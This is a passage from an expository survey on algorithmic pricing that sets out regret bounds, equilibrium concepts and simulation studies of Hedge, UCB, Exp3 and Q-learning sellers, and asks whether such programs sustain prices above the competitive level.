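*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) gives a short derivation, restated here for payoffs. Each of the K prices starts with a weight of 1/K, which Hedge multiplies every round by exp(η × that price's payoff). After T rounds, the logarithm of the total weight is at least η times the best price's total payoff, minus ln K. An inequality due to Hoeffding limits the logarithm's rise in any one round to η times Hedge's expected payoff, plus η²/8. Adding up the rounds and dividing by ηT gives the bound, which holds whatever the rivals do.

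Suppose a seller with 21 prices reprices every ten minutes for a year. With a step of 0.1, the seller's average regret is at most 0.013. With a step of 1, the bound rises to 0.125, nearly all of it from the second term. With a step of 10, the bound is 1.25, which is uninformative because average regret cannot exceed 1 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

Actual regret can be far below the bound. Chotibut and colleagues proved that average regret in the routing game equals N times the average of (x − b)². For the two-round cycle between 0.855 and 0.145, which arises at a step of 10, this is 0.355², or about 0.126. The bound is 1.25, or 0.31 after adjusting for the game's cost range of only 0.5. Each driver's average cost is 0.876, whereas always taking either road would have had an average cost of 0.75 against the same behaviour by the other driver. Regret in this game can never exceed 0.25 at any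 step size, because x is never more than 0.5 away from the equilibrium.

Regret constrains the joint pattern of play. Hartline explains the relevant equilibrium with a mediator who draws a pair of actions and privately recommends one to each player. The pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium if each player, before hearing the recommendation, would rather agree to follow it than commit to any one fixed action. It is a correlated equilibrium if each player still wants to follow the recommendation after hearing it.

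Hedge sellers can correlate their prices without a mediator. They draw prices independently in each round, but their probabilities shift together over time, which correlates their prices across rounds. If every seller's average regret is at most r, no seller could have gained more than r per round by sticking to one price, so average play is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of r. For a small fixed step η, r approaches η/8.

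This restricts the averages to a set but doesn't make them settle within it. In the market with loyal customers, each seller almost always charges whichever price has the highest total payoff so far. Their average regret therefore goes to zero even though the step is fixed, but the average price keeps swinging between about 0.50 and 0.85.

Bandit feedback weakens the guarantee. For a seller with 21 prices and a year of ten-minute rounds, the best step size under full feedback limits average regret to about 0.005. Under bandit feedback, the bound Hartline reports for Exp3 comes to about 0.09.

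### How much the guarantee leaves open

A regret guarantee is more useful for prediction when fewer outcomes are consistent with it. Under all-or-nothing demand, economic theory predicts that two sellers are enough to push the price down to cost. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because it is so far from experience in many markets. Nadav and Piliouras showed in 2010 that low regret alone does not guarantee this price. As Ligett and Piliouras report, two sellers whose regret vanishes can earn substantial profits in this model, although they earn none in any Nash equilibrium. Nadav and Piliouras also found that vanishing regret does lead to the Nash outcome when firms choose quantities instead of prices, and Shi and Zhang later found the same.

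Nadav and Piliouras worked with continuous prices and a linear demand curve. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to finite menus of prices and to every demand curve that never rises with price. For any such curve, if two sellers have the same unit cost, some coarse correlated equilibrium gives each of them at least 1/(4e²) of monopoly profit, or about 3.4 per cent. When Maiti, Liu and colleagues computed the best equilibrium for four common curves, each seller's share approached 1/e, or about 37 per cent. Together, the two sellers would earn nearly three quarters of monopoly profit.

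The figure of 1/e is easy to reproduce when customers buy a fixed total amount at any price up to 1, sellers have no costs and the menu of prices is very fine. Suppose both sellers always charge the same price as each other, but that price varies from round to round. In 37 per cent of rounds the price is 1. In the others it lies between 0.37 and 1, and it exceeds any price p in that range with probability 1/(ep). The average price is 2/e, or 0.74, and each seller gets half of it, or 1/e. A seller who charged p in every round would win the whole market whenever the common price was above p, and would earn p × 1/(ep) = 1/e. This is the same amount, so neither seller would have earned more by charging one fixed price.

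High profits are possible here because each seller's profit is compared only with what one fixed price would have earned. In the rounds when both charge 1, either seller could almost double its profit by charging slightly less. But a seller who charged slightly less than 1 in every round would sell nothing when the common price was low, and the profit lost in those rounds would cancel the gain.

Adding sellers shrinks the set rapidly. With n sellers, the same calculation limits each one's profit to e^−(n−1) of the monopoly profit:

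| Sellers | Highest profit per seller | Highest joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 74% |
| 3 | 14% | 41% |
| 4 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 2% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Maiti and colleagues proved that the decline is exponential for any demand curve that never rises with price, although their general bound is looser. With ten sellers, 100 prices, no costs and fixed demand, this bound allows a joint profit of 22 per cent. In their computations, profits became negligible beyond five sellers. Low regret therefore tightly limits profits in a market with many sellers but rules out little in a duopoly.

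A large fixed step weakens the regret bound further. If both sellers in the fixed-demand duopoly charged the monopoly price in every round, each would earn 0.5 per round but could have earned nearly 1 by undercutting, so their regret would be 0.5 per round. The bound is also 0.5 when the step size is 4, so at step sizes of 4 or more it cannot rule out even permanent monopoly pricing.

Hedge sellers with a fine menu do not stay at the monopoly price in this game, because iterated dominance leaves only the lowest price. Maiti and colleagues stress that their theorem establishes that a profitable equilibrium exists, but does not imply that any given low-regret algorithm reaches it. Finding out whether an algorithm does so requires studying how it explores and updates.

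The algorithms that earn high profits in the proof are unusual. Each seller follows a prearranged list of prices and switches permanently to a standard learning rule if the rival ever departs from the list. These sellers have vanishing regret, but their high profits come from sharing the list in advance and responding to any deviation. This fits Harrington's definition of collusion much better than anything Hedge does.

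### Swap regret and the effect of the step size

Correlated equilibrium gives a much sharper prediction. Maiti and colleagues proved that, when sellers have equal costs, it limits each seller's profit to roughly what the whole market would yield at one menu step above cost. With fixed demand and 100 prices, that is at most 1 per cent of monopoly profit. In the example with a common price, a seller could gain by replacing just one of its prices with the next price down. Swap regret includes this missed gain, so two sellers with vanishing swap regret cannot keep playing the pattern.

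Low swap regret brings everyone's profits down when at least two sellers have it, which in a two-seller market means both. Maiti and colleagues constructed two-seller cases in which one seller has no swap regret, the other has no external regret, and profits stay above a fixed fraction of the monopoly level. In a version with unequal costs and a menu of nearly 800,000 prices, the proof guarantees the sellers only about a hundredth of one per cent of monopoly profit, or less. It shows that one seller with no swap regret does not force profits to zero, but not that profits would be large enough to matter.

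When costs differ, even this stricter equilibrium does not determine the average price, which depends partly on the step size. Maiti and colleagues simulated a duopoly with fixed demand in which the first seller had no costs and the second had a unit cost of either 0.5 or 1. Both sellers used a swap-regret version of Hedge, which runs a separate copy of Hedge for each price on the menu to learn what to charge instead of that price. The menu had 100 prices, and each simulation ran for ten million rounds with full feedback.

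In every correlated equilibrium of this market, the high-cost seller earns nothing. The low-cost seller could in principle charge about as much as its rival's cost and keep all the customers. With a rival cost of 0.5, the most common transaction price was indeed close to 0.5. With a rival cost of 1, it depended on the step sizes:

| Step sizes | Most common transaction price |
|---|---|
| Equal | about 0.8 |
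| Larger for the low-cost seller | about 0.7 |
| Larger for the high-cost seller | about 0.9 |

Maiti and colleagues suggest that a low-cost seller with a larger step undercuts sooner, which drives the price down. A high-cost seller with a larger step retreats sooner from prices at which it loses money, which lets its rival charge more. Changing the step size therefore moved the typical price up or down by about 0.1, although both sellers kept the same kind of regret guarantee.

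Maiti and colleagues also tried regret matching, another learning rule with low swap regret. It produced a similar pattern when one seller was slowed by having to repeat each price for 20 rounds. But its prices settled at different levels in different runs, whereas the Hedge-based version followed much the same path in the two runs they compared. They attribute this partly to Hedge's small step, which they tied to the length of the simulation. Regret matching reacts more strongly to the first few random prices, which can affect where the market ends up.

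## Simulated markets with Hedge and other simple algorithms

Two sellers with low regret can in principle keep most of the monopoly profit, and the proofs that Hedge reaches the Nash price guarantee this only after an enormous number of rounds. Simulations show what happens over shorter periods. Bichler and colleagues simulated learning sellers in the all-or-nothing, linear and logit duopolies described earlier, and in unequal versions of the last two. In the unequal linear market, one seller has a unit cost of 0.20, which moves the Nash prices to 0.45 and 0.50. In the unequal logit market, the sellers differ in both cost and quality. Each seller chose from 21 prices for 250,000 rounds, and each experiment ran ten times with different random seeds.

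The table shows what happened when both sellers in the symmetric linear market used the same algorithm. All the algorithms except Hedge had bandit feedback.

| Algorithm | How it chooses a price | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Weights every price by its total payoff | Near Nash within a few rounds |
| Exp3, mean-based version | Does the same with estimated payoffs, and explores less and less | Near Nash, but much more slowly |
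| Exp3, fixed exploration | Does the same, but explores at a constant rate | Near Nash after about 50,000 rounds |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible profit for each price and takes the highest | Near Nash in fewer rounds than Exp3 |
| ε-greedy | Takes the best average so far, with occasional random prices | Near Nash quickly |
| UCB-Tuned | Takes the best average plus a bonus for rarely tried prices | Above Nash, and erratic |

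Among the four bandit algorithms in the main tests (the mean-based Exp3 was tested separately), only pairs of UCB ("upper confidence bound") sellers kept prices high, and they did so in all five markets. Their prices rose and fell within each run instead of settling at one high level, and differed widely between runs, although the algorithm's only randomness was in how it broke ties. When the two sellers used different algorithms, prices ended close to the Nash price, or slightly above it when one used UCB-Tuned and the other ε-greedy.

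The supplementary tests produced two exceptions. UCB-Tuned also kept prices up against UCB1, an older version of the same algorithm, so prices can stay up even when the two programs differ. Pairs of Q-learning sellers ran for three million rounds and reached high prices late and abruptly.

The tendency toward high prices weakened as the number of UCB sellers grew, but even ten UCB sellers stayed above the Nash price in the linear market. Replacing one UCB seller with a different algorithm lowered prices but did not eliminate this tendency. In a market of ten sellers that mixed UCB with Exp3, prices were high only when UCB sellers were in the majority.

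### Would these tests have revealed cycles?

Bichler and colleagues varied demand, the algorithms and the number of sellers, but step size was not one of their treatments. They kept Exp3's step fixed for simplicity and report that reasonable changes to the algorithms' settings left the results stable.

Testing a wider range of step sizes would have made little difference for Hedge, because with full feedback it ends up at or near the Nash price in the symmetric markets whatever the step size. A test for instability would have required a market like the one with loyal customers, where no price is a best reply to itself. Near-Nash prices in these five duopolies are therefore no evidence that Hedge is stable elsewhere.

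Exp3 is more sensitive to the step size because its payoff estimates are noisy. In the version that Bichler and colleagues used, every price starts each round with an estimated payoff of 1, the maximum. For the price the seller charged, the algorithm then takes the gap between 1 and the actual payoff, divides it by the probability of charging that price, and subtracts the result from the estimate. Suppose a seller with 21 prices explores in a tenth of rounds, so that a price it has almost abandoned keeps a probability of 0.0048. If the seller tries that price and earns 0.1, the estimate falls by 189. With a step of 0.001, this cuts the price's odds by 17 per cent. With a step of 0.1, it divides them by about 160 million. A seller using Exp3 with a large step would therefore jump between prices in a way that could look chaotic but would be caused by lucky and unlucky draws.

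The study could also have missed a cycle because its charts show running medians of prices over 1,000 rounds. If both sellers in the linear market alternated between 0.30 and 0.50, the median would be 0.40 and the price index would be zero. The profit index uses averages and would be about −0.06, which is also hard to distinguish from Nash. The smoothing also makes it impossible to tell exactly how fast Hedge settled.

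### How UCB sellers come to experiment together

The two-price linear market shows how UCB can go wrong. Suppose that both sellers run the same UCB program but happen to try the two prices, 0.40 and 0.80, in opposite orders:

| Round | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | charges 0.40, earns 0.240 | charges 0.80, earns 0 |
| 2 | charges 0.80, earns 0 | charges 0.40, earns 0.240 |
| 3 onwards | same choice as seller 2 | same choice as seller 1 |

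After two rounds, both sellers have the same record for each price. UCB picks the price with the highest score and randomizes only to break ties, so identical records lead to identical choices from then on, and neither seller sees again what it would earn by undercutting alone. Both earn 0.144 when they charge 0.40 and 0.192 when they charge 0.80. The exploration bonus makes them keep returning to both prices, so the early results eventually stop mattering and 0.80 has the better average.

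Hansen, Misra and Pai found this effect in 2021. As Bichler and colleagues describe the study, pairs of UCB sellers competed under linear demand and observed their revenue with random noise. When the noise was small enough, the sellers' price experiments became correlated and their prices ended above the Nash price. Noise matters because it gives the sellers different records, so one may try a low price while the other charges a high one. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, explain that without noise, the two programs' records coincide after exactly two rounds, as in the table.

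Bichler and colleagues' version of UCB-Tuned differs from the 2021 version in that it breaks ties at random and never removes a price from the menu. Prices were still high, which suggests that sellers need not change prices in perfect sync for this to happen. But the prices were also erratic, which suggests that the correlation between sellers came and went.

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) compared deterministic and randomised learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the two-price market. Deterministic algorithms such as UCB always learned to cooperate, which here means keeping prices high. ε-greedy, which chooses at random in some rounds, never did. An ε-greedy seller sometimes charges 0.40 while its rival charges 0.80, and the 0.240 it earns raises its estimate of the profit from charging 0.40.

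But moving together is not enough to keep prices high. Two identical Hedge sellers that use expected payoffs also stay identical, and in this market they end up at 0.40. Hedge evaluates both prices against the rival's current mix, so it counts the gain from undercutting even if neither seller undercuts. UCB misses this gain because it compares the profit from 0.40 in some rounds with the profit from 0.80 in other rounds, when the rival was charging a different price.

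### Sellers who leave rivals out of their demand model

Many pricing programs fit a demand curve to past prices and sales, then charge the price that maximises profit on that curve, rather than keeping a score for each price. Baek and colleagues regard this as much closer to business practice than Q-learning. If the curve leaves out rivals' prices, correlated prices can mislead the seller much as they mislead UCB.

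In the linear market, a seller's sales are 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r, where p is its own price and r its rival's. Suppose that in the seller's records, the rival's price has tended to be λ higher for every unit by which its own price was higher. A higher price then appears to cost the seller only 0.9 − 0.6λ in sales per unit, because the rival's higher price was bringing some customers back. On a straight demand curve, a price is the most profitable one if sales equal that price times the slope. When both sellers charge p, each sells 0.48 − 0.3p, so they stop changing their prices when

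0.48 − 0.3p = (0.9 − 0.6λ) · p, which gives p = 0.48/(1.2 − 0.6λ)

| λ | Apparent loss of sales per unit of price | Price at which both stop |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.40 (Nash) |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.80 (monopoly) |

Economists have long called λ the "conjectural variation", meaning how far a firm expects its rival to follow a price change. These sellers have no such expectation, but the error in their demand estimates makes them behave as if they did. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) proves that λ determines where prices end up in a broad class of markets. The sellers it studies run small price experiments around a current price, fit a linear demand curve to the results and move part of the way towards the price that looks best. Under certain conditions on demand, prices converge to the equilibrium that matches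 the λ's in the data. If the sellers' experiments are independent of each other, or every seller includes all its rivals' prices in its demand model, the λ's are zero and the outcome is Nash.

Sellers could run correlated experiments without intending to. Light and Wang point out that Amazon limits how often software may query and update prices, which encourages repricing in batches at common times. Many sellers also rent the same repricing tools, some of which reset prices at night. Sales events such as Black Friday move many prices at once.

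Positive correlation does not always raise prices if sellers observe some of their rivals. Suppose two small sellers track a major one but not each other, and all three run experiments of the same size. Each small seller's price has a correlation of 0.7 with the major seller's and 0.2 with the other small seller's. Once a small seller accounts for the major seller's price, the remaining variation in its own price is negatively related to the other small seller's price, with λ of about −0.57. The small seller therefore overestimates how many sales it would lose by raising its price. Light and Wang show that prices in such markets can end up below the Nash price.

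Light and Wang's convergence result requires that the price a seller aims for does not react too sharply to current prices. This condition can fail if rivals' prices influence demand too much compared with the seller's own, or if the demand curve bends too much for a straight line to approximate it. Under logit demand, the condition typically holds when market shares are not too large. When it fails, the result no longer guarantees that prices settle, but the same λ's still govern the direction of each price adjustment in the limit. An observer who knew the λ's and the demand curve could predict which way prices would move next, even if they never settled.

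#### Correlation without correlated experiments

Baek and colleagues found that sellers' prices can become correlated even if their experiments are independent. The sellers first charge random prices for a while, then stop experimenting and charge whatever looks best on their fitted curves. If both start below the Nash price, both raise their prices based on those curves. This creates a positive correlation in the data, which flattens the fitted curves, so the sellers raise prices further.

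The outcome depends on the average price during the experiments. Baek and colleagues prove that sellers end above Nash if their averages were on the same side of the Nash price and sufficiently close to each other. In a duopoly, this condition covers at least a quarter of the possible pairs of averages. For identical averages, very small experiments and a long horizon, they derive the final price exactly:

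- If the average was below the Nash price or above the monopoly price, sellers end at the monopoly price.
- If it was between the two, they stay where they were.

The formula for λ suggests why. Every price between the Nash and monopoly levels is the stopping price for some λ between 0 and 1. When the experiments are tiny, a slight shared movement is enough to produce that λ, so sellers who start in this range stop almost at once. No such λ exists for a starting price outside the range, so the sellers move much further together. Shared movement then dominates the data, which pushes λ towards 1 and the price towards the monopoly level.

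Adding sellers does not necessarily prevent prices from ending above Nash. If all the sellers' averages come from a common price band chosen at random, the probability of meeting the condition, and so of ending above Nash, is at least a quarter and rises with the number of sellers. This probability does not measure how far above Nash prices end. Baek and colleagues also simulated apartment rents using demand estimates for Greater Boston, with unequal products, logit demand and a limited number of rounds. Rents again quickly ended up above Nash for many kinds of initial experiments.

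These results depend on the sellers ceasing to experiment. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers who ignore rivals but keep adding random variation to their prices. If the variation shrinks fast enough that its total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the final price depends on chance. In one example, a duopoly has a Nash price of 1.56 and a monopoly price of 2.08, and the typical random variation in price shrinks from 0.16 to 0.016 over 10,000 rounds. One run ends near the Nash price, another near the monopoly price and a third at neither.

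If the variation does not shrink, prices converge to Nash. Independent variation keeps adding to the data while the shared movement fades, so λ goes to zero. In this example, a seller who kept exploring at the initial strength would lose only about one per cent of its Nash revenue.

Wu and Zeevi also ask whether sellers would choose to ignore their rivals. A seller who explores much more than the others learns its best price well, while the others generally keep earning less than their best replies would earn them. Each seller therefore has a reason to explore more, which pushes prices towards the Nash equilibrium. Sellers who include rivals' prices in their models earn more than those who don't, and reach the competitive outcome without the lasting cost of exploration. When firms choose whether to model their rivals, doing so is the better choice whatever the others do.

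This argument is persuasive for firms that can observe the relevant prices and keep experimenting. It is weaker for a landlord that sees few of its rivals' actual rents, or a firm that experiments once and then trusts its estimates. Baek and colleagues' result is more relevant in those cases. The high prices in both cases don't depend on punishment, so they are collusion only under the outcome-based definition.

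### Would firms choose a destabilising step size?

In all these simulations, the researcher chose the learning speed. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) lets the firms choose it. Two firms can each charge a high or a low price, and the low price earns more whatever the rival charges. Each firm's program starts with some probability of charging the high price and lowers that probability at a speed proportional to both the extra profit from the low price and a learning rate that the firm fixed in advance. Both programs therefore end at the low price whatever rates the firms choose. But the firms care about their discounted profits along the way, which depend on how long prices stay high.

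A faster program gains by undercutting sooner. It also changes how quickly its rival learns, and the direction of this effect depends on the market:

| Undercutting gains more against | Effect of one firm's faster learning on the rival | What firms want |
|---|---|---|
| A high-price rival | Slows it down | Always to be faster |
| A low-price rival | Speeds it up | Sometimes to hold back |

In the first case, no pair of rates is an equilibrium, because each firm could always do better by raising its own. If there is a technical maximum, both firms choose it. In the second case, a moderate rate can be an equilibrium if a firm loses enough when its rival cuts its price, compared with what it gains from undercutting.

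Askenazi-Golan and colleagues give an example in which each firm earns 8 if both prices are high and −1 if both are low. If the prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 9 and the other earns −3. Both firms start with a probability of 0.9 of charging the high price, and the discount rate is 1. If one firm's learning rate is 1, the other does best with a rate of about 0.91. In the symmetric equilibrium, both choose a learning rate of about 0.48.

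At that rate, the equations take both firms to the low price after about 2.5 units of time. The equilibrium rate is proportional to the discount rate, so patient firms learn more slowly. With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the firms in this example would take 50 years to reach the competitive price. If they expected to replace their software soon and so discounted at 100 per cent a year, they would take 2.5 years. Either way, customers would wait years for the competitive price, so eventual convergence would help them little.

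The two-price linear market also belongs to the second case, since charging 0.40 instead of 0.80 gains 0.144 against a low-price rival and only 0.048 against a high-price one. But the reason to hold back is too weak there to meet the condition in the paper's appendix. A seller charging 0.40 loses 0.096 if its rival drops from 0.80 to 0.40, which is two thirds of the 0.144 gain. For very patient firms, the condition requires this ratio to be at least about 2.1. The example above meets the condition, with a ratio of 5 against a minimum of about 3.7. So the theorem does not show that firms have a reason to choose slow learning in every market with strategic complements.

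The model shows that firms may have a private reason to keep raising the learning rate. It cannot show whether they would choose steps large enough to cause cycles, because it runs in continuous time and its programs never overshoot. If programs update in separate rounds, repeated increases could in principle lead to steps that overshoot, but overshooting would also cost the firms money, which the model leaves out. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues associate slow learning with capacity limits and strong brand loyalty. The markets in which Hedge fails to settle also have these features, but the low price is not always the better one there, so the theorem does not apply to them.

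### Changing markets and unequal sellers

If sellers change prices every ten minutes, 250,000 rounds take almost five years. Even Exp3, which needed about 50,000 rounds to reach competitive prices, would take most of a year. Demand, costs and the set of sellers stay the same in Bichler and colleagues' main experiments, but in a real market the Nash price might have moved by then.

In one of their additional tests, a single seller has the logit market to itself for the first 50,000 rounds, and then a rival enters. The first seller starts to lower its price at once, but with both Exp3 and Thompson sampling, prices have not fallen all the way to the competitive level by the end. The first seller has learned to avoid low prices, and in some cases the probability of choosing them is so close to zero that a computer might treat it as zero.

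A larger step would not solve this problem for Hedge. During its 50,000 rounds alone, a price of 1.80 would earn a full-feedback Hedge seller 0.112 more per round than 1.50. Against a rival charging 1.50, a price of 1.50 earns 0.066 more per round than 1.80. After the rival's entry, 1.50 would therefore need about 84,000 rounds, or 19 months, to catch up with 1.80 in total payoff. The step size does not affect this delay because it multiplies the old and new payoffs equally.

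Greater complexity also slows learning. Bichler and colleagues simulated a market based on American breakfast cereals, with five unequal firms and 24 products. A separate program set the price of each product, and programs belonging to the same firm shared its total profit as their reward. With Exp3, prices rose steeply and then declined steadily over 500,000 rounds, more slowly in one of the two cities than in the other. With Thompson sampling, some of the five runs in one city ended with high prices, while others ended much closer to the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues suspect that slow convergence is the reason. When each program received only its own product's profit, prices became competitive fairly quickly.

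Sellers who expect change would do better to discount old payoffs, as some learning rules do. But in the routing games, Bielawski and colleagues found that forgetting lowers the step size at which play with equal roads becomes unstable, so a program built for a changing market may also be more prone to cycles. Testing this in price competition would require markets without a pure Nash price, a range of fixed steps and forgetting rates, and sellers who start with different beliefs. It would also require individual price records, since medians over 1,000 rounds could hide the cycles.

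## Simulated markets with Q-learning and language models

Unlike Hedge, Q-learning can learn that a price cut today leads to a price war tomorrow, because it scores each price separately for every recent history of prices. It is the standard algorithm in research on algorithmic collusion, and many of the best-known simulations in which sellers settle on high prices use it.

### How Q-learning works

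Suppose a pricing program remembers what both sellers charged in the last round. That pair of prices is the current state, s. For every price a, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted profit from charging a now and pricing as well as possible afterwards. At the end of the round it sees its own profit and the new state s′, and it updates one estimate:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [profit + δ · (highest Q in state s′)]

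The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest evidence, and the discount factor δ sets how much the next round counts relative to this one. The program normally charges the price with the highest estimate in the current state, but occasionally explores by picking a price at random.

The two-price linear market illustrates the effect of memory. If the rival charges 0.80 as long as both sellers did so last round, and 0.40 otherwise, then with δ = 0.95 staying at 0.80 is worth 0.192/0.05 = 3.84. Undercutting earns 0.240 once and 0.144 in every later round, for a discounted total of 2.98. A Q-learner with accurate estimates therefore stays at 0.80. If the rival always charges 0.80, undercutting is worth 4.80 and waiting one more round to undercut is worth 4.75, so the Q-learner undercuts immediately. A Hedge seller would move towards 0.40 in both cases.

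Q-learning also has only bandit feedback. With 15 prices and two sellers, the program has 225 states and a table of 3,375 estimates, and each round updates only one estimate. Learning is therefore slow, and the program needs a lot of random exploration to fill in the table.

### High prices backed by punishment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two such programs into the logit duopoly described earlier, with a Nash price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.93. The programs chose among 15 prices, from slightly below Nash to slightly above monopoly. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. The average profit index lay between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the combination.

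To find out why neither seller undercut the other, they forced one program, after learning had ended, to cut its price for one round to the level that would earn it most in that round. Both programs then returned to their learned strategies. The rival cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the cut lowered the deviating seller's discounted profit. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 however large the first cut was, and the deviating seller lost 3 to 4 per cent on average.

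After a small price cut, both sellers went lower still in the next round before recovering. A system drifting back to its resting point would not do that, so this looks like real punishment, and it satisfies Harrington's definition of collusion. Two control experiments support this interpretation. When Calvano and colleagues removed the memory of past prices, profits were only slightly above what the spacing of the price menu would explain. When they kept the memory but lowered δ to 0.35, so that future losses hardly counted, the index fell from 0.85 to 0.16.

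High profits survived several changes to the market, though not undiminished:

| Change | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Baseline duopoly | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Random demand, unseen in advance | 0.80 to 0.70, falling as the shocks grow |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

Random entry weakened the sellers' strategies the most. Fewer than a tenth of those sessions ended with both sellers playing a best reply to each other, and punishments were often too mild to deter price cuts. Shocks sellers can observe may be less of an obstacle to collusion. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, simulated Q-learners that see the state of demand before setting prices, and found that patient ones charge the same high price in every state.

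### How much of the stability is built in

In these experiments, the probability that a seller picks a random price falls as e^(−βt), where t is the round number. Calvano and colleagues counted a session as converged once each seller's highest-rated price in each of the 225 states had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions met this criterion.

This test is easier to pass than it sounds because the sellers experiment less over time. In the middle of the range of settings, β is 0.00001 and the average session took 850,000 rounds. By then the probability of a random price had fallen to 0.02 per cent. Over the last 100,000 rounds, each seller would have picked a random price only about 35 times, and so would have learned hardly anything new about most of the 225 states. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that convergence comes only when experimentation has nearly ended.

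Fading exploration also rules out chaos in any market. Once the strategies are fixed and the random choices have stopped, each pair of prices determines the next. There are only 225 possible pairs, so prices must start to repeat within 225 rounds. The only open question is the length of the repeating sequence, which is one if prices are constant.

In a closer look at one setting, more than a third of sessions ended in a longer sequence:

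| How prices ended | Share of sessions | Profit index | Both sellers playing best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 64% | 0.86 | 67% |
| Two-round cycle | 24% | 0.85 | 29% |
| Longer cycle | 12% | 0.79 | 3% |

Calvano and colleagues suggest that the two-round cycles may be movements around a price that was not among the prices available to the sellers, and that the longer cycles may arise because it is difficult to coordinate by trial and error. Sellers whose prices never settled earned almost as much as those whose prices did.

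The design therefore guarantees that behaviour will eventually become regular, but not that prices will be high. The short-sighted sellers and the sellers without memory reduced their exploration in the same way, and their prices ended up much closer to Nash. A firm might deploy a program like this by training it, switching off exploration and leaving the strategy alone. But a firm whose costs and rivals keep changing would have to keep exploring, and these results are a poor guide to its prices.

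### Sellers who take turns

Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, objected that competing programs are unlikely to change their prices at the same moment. In Klein's simulations, two Q-learners take turns setting prices, each responding only to its rival's current price. When few prices are available, the programs often settle on a collusive equilibrium with punishment for undercutting. With more prices, they increasingly end up in Edgeworth cycles. These cycles keep average prices above the competitive level, but they are generally not equilibria, so at least one seller could do better by changing its strategy.

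That finding matters for predicting collusion because real price menus are finely spaced. A simulation with seven prices may show a steady collusive price where the same algorithm would cycle with a realistic menu.

In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda ran Klein's seven-price version 1,000 times and sorted the runs by where they ended instead of averaging them. Demand is all-or-nothing, costs are zero and the monopoly price is 0.50. Siegieda then repeated the experiment with sellers whose memories differ.

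| Where prices ended | Both remember the rival's last price | One of them remembers nothing | One also remembers its own last price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | none | 74% | none |
| 0.33 | 42% | 16% | 41% |
| 0.50 (monopoly) | 25% | 8% | 51% |
| 0.67 | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Edgeworth cycle | 30% | none | 5% |

The runs within each column used the same algorithm, settings and market, and differed only in their random seeds. The outcome depended on what happened to each pair of sellers while they were still exploring. Even someone who knew the software completely could therefore predict only the probabilities of different outcomes for a particular pair.

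Siegieda concludes that unequal memories stabilise collusion. They do make prices steadier, but not always higher. When one seller has no memory, three quarters of runs end at the lowest price above zero, where each seller earns 0.069 a round, compared with 0.061 in the most competitive equilibrium of the turn-taking game, which is itself a price cycle.

In the cycling runs, the average posted price overstates what customers pay. It is about 0.46, well above the 0.33 at which the largest group of runs settled, but customers buy from the cheaper seller, and the lower of the two prices averages only 0.30. Customers therefore do slightly better in these cycles than at the steady price of 0.33, even though the average posted price is higher. Sellers earn 0.094 a round in the cycles and 0.110 at the steady price. Measured from the competitive benchmark of 0.061, the cycles capture about half of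 the possible gain from collusion and the steady price about three quarters.

### Objections to the Q-learning results

The most practical objection is that the programs learn too slowly. At one price change an hour, 850,000 rounds take 97 years, and even at one every ten minutes they take 16. Partly for this reason, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, among others, doubt that the simulations apply to real markets. They also ask why a firm would choose Q-learning if a different program could exploit it while it is still learning. Calvano and colleagues reply to the objection about time that they deliberately chose a slow algorithm, and that their programs begin to raise prices long before meeting the convergence test.

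Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested whether a more modern algorithm, soft actor-critic, is faster. One neural network estimates how profitable each price is, and another chooses prices. Experience with one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices, so the program does not have to fill in a table entry by entry. In the same logit duopoly, 100 pairs of sellers reached an average profit index of about 0.30 after 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly pricing, with individual pairs between 0.10 and 0.60.

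This is much faster than Q-learning, but the evidence of collusion is weaker. Frick forced each seller in turn to undercut for one round and found that this was unprofitable in 36 per cent of cases. In the rest, it was usually profitable, though typically by only hundredths of a per cent. An index of 0.30 is also modest for this market. By direct calculation, two sellers who drew their prices at random from the permitted range would score about 0.5.

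Soft actor-critic never stops exploring, so Frick had to switch off the randomness to see whether prices had settled. With the learned strategies frozen, none of the pairs cycled on its own. After a forced price cut, about half went into a small two-round cycle that died away as prices recovered. As with Q-learning, these results describe strategies that have stopped changing, so they leave open how prices would move among sellers who keep learning.

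Proximal policy optimisation, another algorithm in the same study, passed an index of 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds, or five weeks if prices are set every ten minutes. It did so by charging high prices whatever the rival did. The fastest algorithm to reach high prices in these tests therefore used no punishment, and a competitor could have exploited it by undercutting.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes raised a more basic objection, that standard Q-learning updates only its estimate for the price it charged. Frick reports that they gave the programs enough economic knowledge to work out what the other prices would have earned, and updated all the estimates every round. The programs therefore had the information about undercutting that the UCB sellers lacked. Learning became much faster, and prices typically converged to Nash.

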